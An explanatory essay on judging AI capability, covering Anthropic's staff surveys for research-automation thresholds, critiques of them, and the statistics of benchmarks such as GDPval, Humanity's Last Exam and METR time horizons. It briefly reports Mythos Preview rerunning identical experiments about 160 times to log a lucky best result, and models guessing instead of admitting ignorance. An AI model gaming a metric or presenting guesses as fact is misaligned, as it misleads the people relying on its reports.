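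In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model passed most of one set of research tasks and scored 0.604 on another, where the limit was 0.6. A system card is a company's description of a model's abilities and safety tests. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that most of the tests were saturated. One test was to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times as fast with the usual software around the model, and 427 times as fast with an experimental version.

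Anthropic therefore relied more on what its staff thought. The table also covers the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Anthropic offered this model only to selected partners in April, largely because it was good at hacking.

| | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff asked | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| How Anthropic chose them | Mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | A deliberate mix, including infrastructure and maintenance staff | Not stated |
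| Question | Can it completely automate a junior researcher? | Is it more likely than not that it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools? | Can it replace an entry-level researcher now, or with three months' work on tools? |
| First answers | None said yes | 2 said it already could, 3 said it was likely | 1 said it already could, 4 gave it a 50% chance |
| Follow-up | None reported | With the 5 who had said yes | None |
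| Reported gain in productivity | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152%, range 30% to 700% | About fourfold |

Anthropic decided each time that the model had not crossed the threshold.

### Eighteen heavy users

The survey on Opus 4.5 was more careful than most informal expert tests. Each participant spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes and kept transcripts. Anthropic also set a numerical bar, under which it would rule the ability out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. Up to eight people could have said yes to full automation without changing the result. None did, although two called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats.

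The median gain of 100% means twice the output, which was well below the bar, while the mean gain of 220% means 3.2 times the output, which would have been above it. The median was a reasonable choice because a few enthusiasts can raise a mean a lot. But there were only 18 people, and whether one of Anthropic's two conditions held depended on which average it used.

### Five people who said yes

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved away from relying on the opinions of heavy users because their work might be unusually easy to automate, which would distort the picture of research across the company. Anthropic acknowledged that this had a drawback, since people need a lot of experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it.

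This time Anthropic set no numerical bar, saying only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many yes answers in most or all areas of the company's research. Eleven of the 16 respondents said that a replacement was unlikely within three months, and five disagreed. Several of those five had given other answers inconsistent with that view. Some, for example, thought the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and, by its account, they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In its summary, it reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become a replacement.

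The decision rested mainly on this survey, and Anthropic called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". Anthropic also looked at how staff used Claude Code and found a significant number of real tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

The decision also mattered less in practice than it might seem. Crossing the threshold would require a risk report, but Anthropic had already promised in the Opus 4.5 card to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that the report wouldn't depend on close calls. It wrote one for Opus 4.6.

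### The case for asking staff

Anthropic's researchers know what a junior colleague's work involves, and they can try a new model on the same work every day. No remaining test could rule out a model's ability to do that work. A test involving several weeks of ambiguous work would take weeks to run and a long time to build. Anthropic thought that even a representative set of tasks might take more resources and be less informative than studying how models affected its own research.

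Staff also noticed things that a score would not have shown. They reported that Opus 4.6 lacked "taste", overlooked the effects of changes that the automatic tests didn't cover, and struggled to revise a plan when given new information. Several still thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, since it sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day with some help. These comments are probably more useful than the vote because they explain how a model could do many of a junior researcher's tasks without being able to do the job.

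People who use a model daily can credibly say that it can't fully automate a job today, because they see it fail at routine parts of the work. But Anthropic asked about the next three months, with better tools. Daily use is a weaker guide to that question, which requires a forecast of how much better elicitation could improve the model's results. The experimental software more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result on the code test, so such a forecast could be far off.

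### What a 50% question can rule out

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of the card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had asked the wrong question. Staff had to say whether a replacement was more likely than not, but ruling out an ability means showing that it is very unlikely. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, all of them would still have answered no. Mowshowitz thought even a 10% chance should trigger the stronger safeguards. He also wanted to know how many yes answers would have forced Anthropic to act.

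After seeing the questionnaire, METR made the same objection in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which assesses a company report that relied on this survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which covered everything under 50%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

METR rated this as a significant problem and the small number of respondents as a minor one, which seems right. If the 16 had been a random sample, as many as 17% of staff could have thought yes even though none of the 16 did. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers about their everyday use of Claude, and the same result from a group that size would lower the limit to about 2%. But even with more respondents, a "no" could still have meant a 40% chance.

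### Checking only the yes answers

It was reasonable to contact people whose answers contradicted each other. But Anthropic contacted only people who had said yes, so the count of yes answers could fall but not rise. If some of those five had imagined an easier threshold than the real one, some of the other 11 may have imagined a harder one, such as replacing an experienced researcher. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by asking all 16 the same follow-up questions.

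Mowshowitz suspected that the conversations amounted to reminding people how important it was not to say yes. METR, which received summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But METR learned that one of the five had never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic had concluded that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report.

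The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. Its title named the safety level at stake, and its opening line described their answers as one of the main inputs to the decision. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes in the first part of his review, saw a clear potential for "groupthink and professional/social pressure". Employees have an interest in their company's releases, and the survey can't have been anonymous, since Anthropic knew whom to contact. Still, almost a third of respondents initially said yes on a form that stated what was at stake, so any pressure at that stage can't have been overwhelming. Pressure could more easily have affected a follow-up conversation prompted by someone's answer.

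Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, thought relying on a survey broke the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. In his view, following that policy would probably have meant pausing AI development.

### Knowing a model well enough

METR also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work, because its experiment had shown that experienced developers badly misjudged their speed. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model guessed what it could do with better tools. Anthropic had reported at least two hours of testing per person for Opus 4.5 but gave no such figure for Opus 4.6, which it released less than three months later. METR asked Anthropic to report what access people had and for how long. Including more occasional users made the sample more typical of the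 company, but probably also meant that the average respondent knew the model less well.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field. Given only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. METR was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though Anthropic removed nothing. Mowshowitz also thought releasing the model was right, but he complained that the same procedure could not be trusted to stop a more dangerous model.

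### A different threshold for Mythos Preview

Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, such as by doubling the pace. The second condition covers a gap that METR found in the argument about Opus 4.6, which is that AI could speed up progress enormously by carrying out all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

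In the survey on Mythos Preview, Anthropic still asked about an entry-level researcher. A clear no would have remained useful, because a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole staff, though it would have been weaker evidence about the pace of progress. The answer was not a clear no, since five of the 18 respondents thought that the model already was a replacement or had an even chance of becoming one. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had in February, but it didn't repeat that one-sided follow-up.

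Anthropic now relied mainly on a broader kind of staff opinion in deciding that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. Employees had used the model extensively, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This was the Responsible Scaling Officer's own judgement, based on talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic considered it well informed but conceded that its basis was difficult to show to outsiders.

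Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, a user asked whether one of Anthropic's services accepts two user messages in a row. The model said that it did, then said just as confidently that it didn't. When the user told it to try, the messages went through. In another, the model reran experiments about 160 times, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. Anthropic picked these cases because it thought they were typical. They are evidence that serious lapses of judgement happen, but readers can't tell from them how often.

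Anthropic also investigated claims by several people, made in the first weeks, that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. It found that each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what had first been claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic pointed out that checking only the positive claims could bias the result, a problem that its follow-up on Opus 4.6 also had.

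### What a fourfold gain would mean

Under the new threshold, the productivity estimates matter more. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, and Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with its own experience. If AI had made the company's progress four times as fast, the model would easily have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic argued that progress also depends on computing power, because promising ideas need large experiments. It estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity less than doubles the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a gain about ten times as large.

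Suppose that multiplying researchers' output by U multiplies the pace of progress by U^e. If it takes a 40-fold gain in output to double the pace, then 40^e = 2, so e is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then multiplies the pace by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. But if e were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace. Whether a fourfold gain is enough therefore depends heavily on e, which Anthropic did not publish.

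Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the 4x estimate. Taken at face value, the estimate means AI would be worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. The post asks whether Anthropic really believes this. According to its full title, the author would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were true. A more modest explanation is that staff were thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most.

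Later in 2026, Anthropic continued to judge its models against its staff. In June, it described Mythos 5 as well below the level of its engineers and improving at the expected rate, and said METR's testing supported this. It reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, the model's successor. Both judgements have an outside check or a stated comparison that the vote on Opus 4.6 lacked, although "well below" is no easier to measure than "drop-in replacement".

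### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's 2025 safety framework set a comparable threshold, which a model would cross if it could help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer could. To assess its models that year, OpenAI relied mainly on scored tasks, such as reproducing published research and making code changes that its own engineers had made. Google DeepMind also used research engineering tasks. Mowshowitz complained that Google's overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro often left out the results.

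Scored tasks avoid the problems of a staff survey, but they stop being informative once models pass them, as Anthropic's did. Researchers at other companies presumably have opinions about their models too. Anthropic drew more criticism for using such opinions partly because it published enough detail for critics to examine.

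## Turning expert questions into a graded test

Anthropic began relying on its staff's opinions because its models had outgrown the scored tests. Most specialists who try out a model have no scored test. To turn their questions into one, they need enough fairly chosen questions, a correct answer key, and graders who don't know who produced each answer. All of this takes time or money, and even large, expensive tests have failed to meet some of these requirements.

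### Ten questions or a thousand

Suppose a tax lawyer asks a model ten questions and it gets eight right. Her best estimate of its success rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the model might fail on about half of such questions or on only one in 17. Even if it got all ten right, its failure rate could be as high as 26%.

More questions narrow the interval, but slowly. For a score of p on n questions, the margin of error is roughly:

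1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The table uses a slightly more exact formula that also works for small samples.

| Number of questions | 95% interval for a model that gets 80% right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Ten questions are also too few to compare two models. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the weaker model will match or beat the stronger one on a ten-question test about 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the lawyer would need to ask each model roughly 300 questions.

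Trying each task only once can also make a model look less capable than it is. If the lawyer tries ten tasks once each, and the model succeeds 70% of the time on each, she will record about three as things it can't do. If she tries each task three times, the chance that the model fails a given task every time is 0.3³, or under 3%.

### Too many hard questions

A larger test doesn't help if the questions are unlike the work. Suppose a model gets 40% of hard questions right and 95% of easy ones. If half the questions on the lawyer's test are hard, the model's score will be:

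0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 95% = 67.5%

If only 5% of her ordinary work is hard, its success rate there will be:

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 95% = 92.25%

The model is the same in both calculations. A thousand questions in the same proportions would give her a very precise estimate of 68%, but that would still greatly understate how well the model does on her ordinary work.

She can still use the test if she labels each question as hard or easy and keeps a log of a few normal weeks. She can then calculate a success rate for each kind of question and weight it by how often that kind appears in the log. The log also helps with the opposite problem. A senior specialist whom colleagues consult only about hard cases should use the 40%, because an average over everyone's work would make the model look much too good.

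### Ten experts with one scale

*Credible Without Credit* (Peskoff and Stewart, 2023) was an early attempt to make expert questions comparable. Peskoff and Stewart recruited ten experts in fields from toxicology to ballroom dancing, and each expert wrote five common questions and five specialised ones. ChatGPT and YouChat, a chatbot built for search, answered all 100, and the experts scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Both systems are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

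The experts found nearly all the answers well written, with an average of 4.5 for coherence. Accuracy varied much more. Of the 200 answers, 111 got one of the top two scores and 38 got one of the bottom two. Seven of the ten experts gave at least one answer the lowest score. Answers to specialised questions scored only 0.16 points lower than answers to common ones. Seven experts would recommend the chatbots for general questions about their field, but only three would recommend ChatGPT for professional use, and none would recommend YouChat for it.

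The experts used the same scale but applied different standards. The opera expert asked whether Maria Callas, who was born in New York, was American. ChatGPT's "no" got a 1, but YouChat's "yes" got only a 2. A linguist gave another answer a 2 while acknowledging that some linguists would agree with it. The neuroscientist gave top marks for accuracy to an answer that cited a journal article neither she nor the researchers could find.

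For this reason, Peskoff and Stewart warned readers to be careful with the averages. They also found the experts through their own contacts, used one reply per question, and did not try to improve the prompt. The main weakness, though, is that only one person marked each answer. A second marker could have shown how much of a score came from the answer and how much from the expert.

### Several graders for each piece of work

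OpenAI's GDPval, which Mollick praised, used several graders. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, chosen to cover much of what people in each occupation do. At least three people reviewed each task before any model attempted it. OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for its main results. Each model did each of these three times, and three professionals compared each result with a human expert's work, making 1,980 comparisons per model.

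The professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. To see what this means, suppose that one piece of work is always better and that each grader independently has a probability q of recognising it. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives a q of about 0.82, so a single expert would pick the wrong piece almost one time in five. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. These figures are rough, because real graders can also call a tie and for some pairs neither piece is better. A majority vote also doesn't correct a preference that most graders share, as Arena's votes show.

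Even with the models' names hidden, a grader who had used these systems could sometimes have guessed which one had done the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. These results are from 2025 and are a poor guide to today's models. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, removed a version of GDPval from its main index.

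A win rate treats all losses as equal, so OpenAI asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. In 23% of the ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better. In about 29%, they rated it bad or worse, including about 3% in which they rated it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or would have insulted a customer.

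GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so catastrophic failures made up just under 2% of its work. Someone who gave it ten tasks would have had only about a one-in-six chance of seeing one. An expert could easily spend an evening with the model without seeing the kind of mistake that matters most.

With a measured rate, people can also calculate whether using a model is worthwhile. GPT-5 did these tasks about 90 times as fast as a person, who needed 404 minutes on average. But an expert took 109 minutes to check the result, and would have had to redo the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5 did not win. The average time per task is then:

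4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert works only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the same method results in a slowdown. The calculation leaves out the damage from a catastrophic mistake that the expert misses.

Even in a test this careful, the results depend on how the model is prompted. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and check them before submitting them, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Their prompts were also more complete than most people's. In a separate experiment, they cut the prompts to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse. A manager who gives a model a brief request that a colleague would understand should therefore expect worse results than the published win rate suggests.

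### Questions that models had already failed

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from experts in many fields. Its developers released it in 2025, when leading models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests. To make sure the questions were difficult, they first tried them on models. The reviewer instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) required reviewers to discard any exact-answer question that a model had answered correctly. Reviewers were expected to spend three to five minutes on a question, and didn't have to check an answer that would take more than five minutes to work out.

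Keeping only the questions that models fail keeps both hard questions and questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers. If models get 80% of the 950 sound questions right, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too, because models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the key. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240). If models got 90% of the sound questions right, it would be about 34%, so reviewers need to be more careful as models improve.

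FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, later estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. The exam's developers did their own check and estimated 18%. Even 18% is large compared with the differences between leading models that people use the exam to measure.

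Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689, in some cases because experts disagreed. The problems included unclear wording and missing information, so these figures don't show that nearly three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong.

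The researchers work for Alibaba, which makes its own models, and they used models to help check the answers, which could have biased the answer key towards answers that models tend to give. They reduced this risk by having outside specialists review the questions and their own experts make the final decisions. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the exam in its index with a refined version of 1,000 questions.

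Even with a perfect answer key, a score on this exam doesn't measure a model's success rate on expert questions in general. The developers removed questions that models could answer, so scores start out far too low, as with the tax lawyer's test with too many hard questions. The exam can still show which of two later models does better on the remaining questions.

### Fifty problems in theoretical physics

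In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping questions that models could answer. They asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of. Each problem had to be relevant to current research and have an unpublished answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve.

Many contributors made a problem by changing something in a calculation they had already published. One problem was to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a result about a kind of black hole in five-dimensional space. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to redo the work. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake an expert would have noticed immediately.

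The researchers asked for numerical answers so that a program could check them. They ran five agents, once with web search and once without, and gave them no hints.

| Model running the agent | Correct with web search, out of 50 | Correct without web search, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
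| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at a total cost of $116, or about $2.30 per problem. That score is compatible with a true success rate from about 90% to 99.6% on problems like these. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, plus three more, but this doesn't establish that Astra is better. If the models were equally good, each of those three problems would be equally likely to favour either model, and all three would favour the same model one time in four.

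GLM scored higher without web search, which shows another limit of the arithmetic. Several problems on electronic structure were linked, and in the run with web search GLM made an early sign error that spoiled later answers. Because one mistake can cause several failures, the 50 problems provide less information than 50 independent ones would. They also cover 11 areas, and only two are in particle physics. Two right answers out of two are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%, so a particle physicist can learn little about their own subject from the overall score.

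Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they learned that the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answers were right. This is a serious problem for the informal expert test, which assumes that the expert can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A physicist who tried one of these problems at home and checked the answer against their own notes would probably have reported a mistake by the model.

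Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the key can raise a model's score but not lower it. Anthropic's check was similarly one-sided, since it followed up only the staff who had said yes. The bias is much smaller in this test, because if an expert and a model independently arrive at the same hard-to-guess number, both are probably right. They could still both be wrong if they share a source of error, such as a mistake in a published formula. Some experts had also used AI to help solve their problems, so their answers weren't always independent, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some had leaked.

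The one problem Astra failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No model solved it, and the researchers themselves say the solution involves some play on the terms in the question. So the test is nearly saturated for the strongest model but still separates the weaker ones.

The test also covers only part of a physicist's job. Every problem in it was ready to calculate, but the researchers point out that physicists first have to choose a good question. In their experience, current agents aren't good at switching to a simpler and equally interesting problem when they get stuck, and the new problems they suggest tend to focus on dull details. These are informal impressions, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't put numbers on them and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

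### How often a model guesses

Some important model behaviors are almost impossible to measure with a few questions. One is how often a model guesses instead of responding "I don't know." Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a large set of factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports guess rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

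Astra also got more facts right than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can know a lot and still guess often. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of someone's questions and guesses on 59% of the rest. Then about 12% of its replies will be wrong answers presented as facts, and in about 8% it will admit that it doesn't know.

A tester can observe how often a model guesses only on questions it can't answer. A model that knows 80% of the answers will miss about four of 20 questions. If it guesses on two of those four, the 95% interval for its guessing rate runs from 15% to 85%. To measure the rate to within five percentage points, a tester would need about 370 missed questions, which means asking more than 1,800 in total. Experts who ask about the main topics of their own field may need more, because a model is most likely to know those answers.

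### Leaked questions and tests that become too easy

Graded tests become less useful as their questions leak and models' scores approach the maximum. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, from its index because the test was saturated. It also gave more weight to private tests to prevent companies from gaming the results. By late October, tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the index, and Artificial Analysis had removed saturated and public questions from AA-Omniscience.

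A drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't check them for errors and have to trust that the owner has. Researchers at FutureHouse and Alibaba could find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read its questions and answers. AA-Omniscience had errors too, and Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and wrong questions in it that autumn.

### Measuring longer tasks

METR tries to avoid saturation by asking how long a task a model can do. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR gives models many tasks that people have also done, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the odds of success on a task of length t are:

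odds = (h/t)^β

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, so a model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds at 12-hour tasks only 50% of the time. If β is 1, its odds on a three-hour task are 4 to 1, so it succeeds 80% of the time.

This measure can run out of hard tasks too. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, and even the enlarged set was nearly saturated. METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often in order to estimate the horizon, and it had few of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about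 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that prediction was much too low.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. Having two specialists do each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work. At the $150 an hour METR paid in its first experiment with programmers, that would cost $480,000, plus the cost of writing and checking the tasks. For some of its long tasks, METR has instead relied on estimates of how long people would need.

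In an independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied such choices and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical specialists.

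Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to check whether longer tasks are harder for AI. Among tasks of two to 30 minutes, difficulty barely rose with length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady trend in the horizon doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in ability.

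Measuring models had become even harder by November, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's updated results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

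These additions make the evaluation more like real research, but they bring back some of the weaknesses of informal testing. When a program can't check the work, METR has to ask experts to judge it, and they may apply different standards, as the experts in Peskoff and Stewart's study did. A result of zero useful designs is at least easier to interpret than a small difference in average scores.

Tasks that a program can check may also be neater than the ones people do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a broader index of model scores, and employees may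 choose tasks unlike those in a test. But gaps this large are a good reason not to assume that a benchmark horizon applies to a particular office.

### A saved personal benchmark

An individual expert can't hire graders for 1,980 comparisons, but reusing the same questions is still much better than asking new ones each time. Edward Yang, a programmer who blogs as ezyang, argued in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* that people who use models for coding should save some of their tasks and rerun them on each new model. Yang objected that the popular tests consist mostly of contest problems, teaching exercises and bug fixes, which are only a small part of what programmers want from a model.

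The method builds on a set of nearly 100 tests that another programmer, Nicholas Carlini, took from his own conversations with models. Yang uses models as usual and follows three steps:

1. When a leading model fails a task on the first try, save the prompt.
2. Work out how you knew that the answer was wrong, and turn that into an automatic test.
3. Find some prompt or model that passes, to make sure that the test itself works.

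In one case, Yang asked a model to adapt a program that turns recordings of a computer terminal into animated images, so that it would produce plain text instead. The model didn't quite reproduce the original program's rule for when to start a new frame. It succeeded once Yang explained the rule, but he thought it should have succeeded without the explanation, so he kept the task. The third step helps protect against wrong answer keys like those that spoiled parts of Humanity's Last Exam.

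Saving only failures, however, creates a selection effect. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of tries at each of 100 tasks. It will fail about 30 of them on the first try, and a programmer who saves those 30 has a test on which the model scored zero. If the programmer reran the same model, it would pass about 21. A new model that passed 21 might be no better than the old one. Rerunning the old model alongside the new one, preferably several times, corrects for this.

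A collection of failures also can't show how well a model does on ordinary work. To measure that, the programmer could save every tenth request, whether or not the model succeeded. A thousand requests would give 100 typical tasks, enough to estimate a success rate to within about eight percentage points.

Experts in other fields can do something similar, though without a program to check the answers they have to write their own key. The tax lawyer could save each question with the answer she eventually settled on and the points that any good answer must include. Humphries's 50 documents, each with a correct transcription, are a more elaborate version of the same idea. A reader of Yang's post kept a simpler collection, which included the puzzle of making 24 from the numbers 5, 5, 5 and 1. No chatbot the reader tried could solve it until OpenAI's o1. (The answer is 5 × (5 − 1/5).)

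When there is no automatic test, the lawyer should also ask a colleague to remove the models' names and shuffle the answers before she marks them, so that she can't tell which came from the new model she has just paid for. If the colleague also marks a few answers, the lawyer will find out how often another specialist disagrees with her.

Yang hopes that many people will publish their tests, so that developers can see what users need. But a published test can end up in training data, like Knuth's twenty questions. The lawyer could publish half of her questions, chosen at random, and keep the other half private. If a later model does much better on the published half, it was probably trained on the answers.
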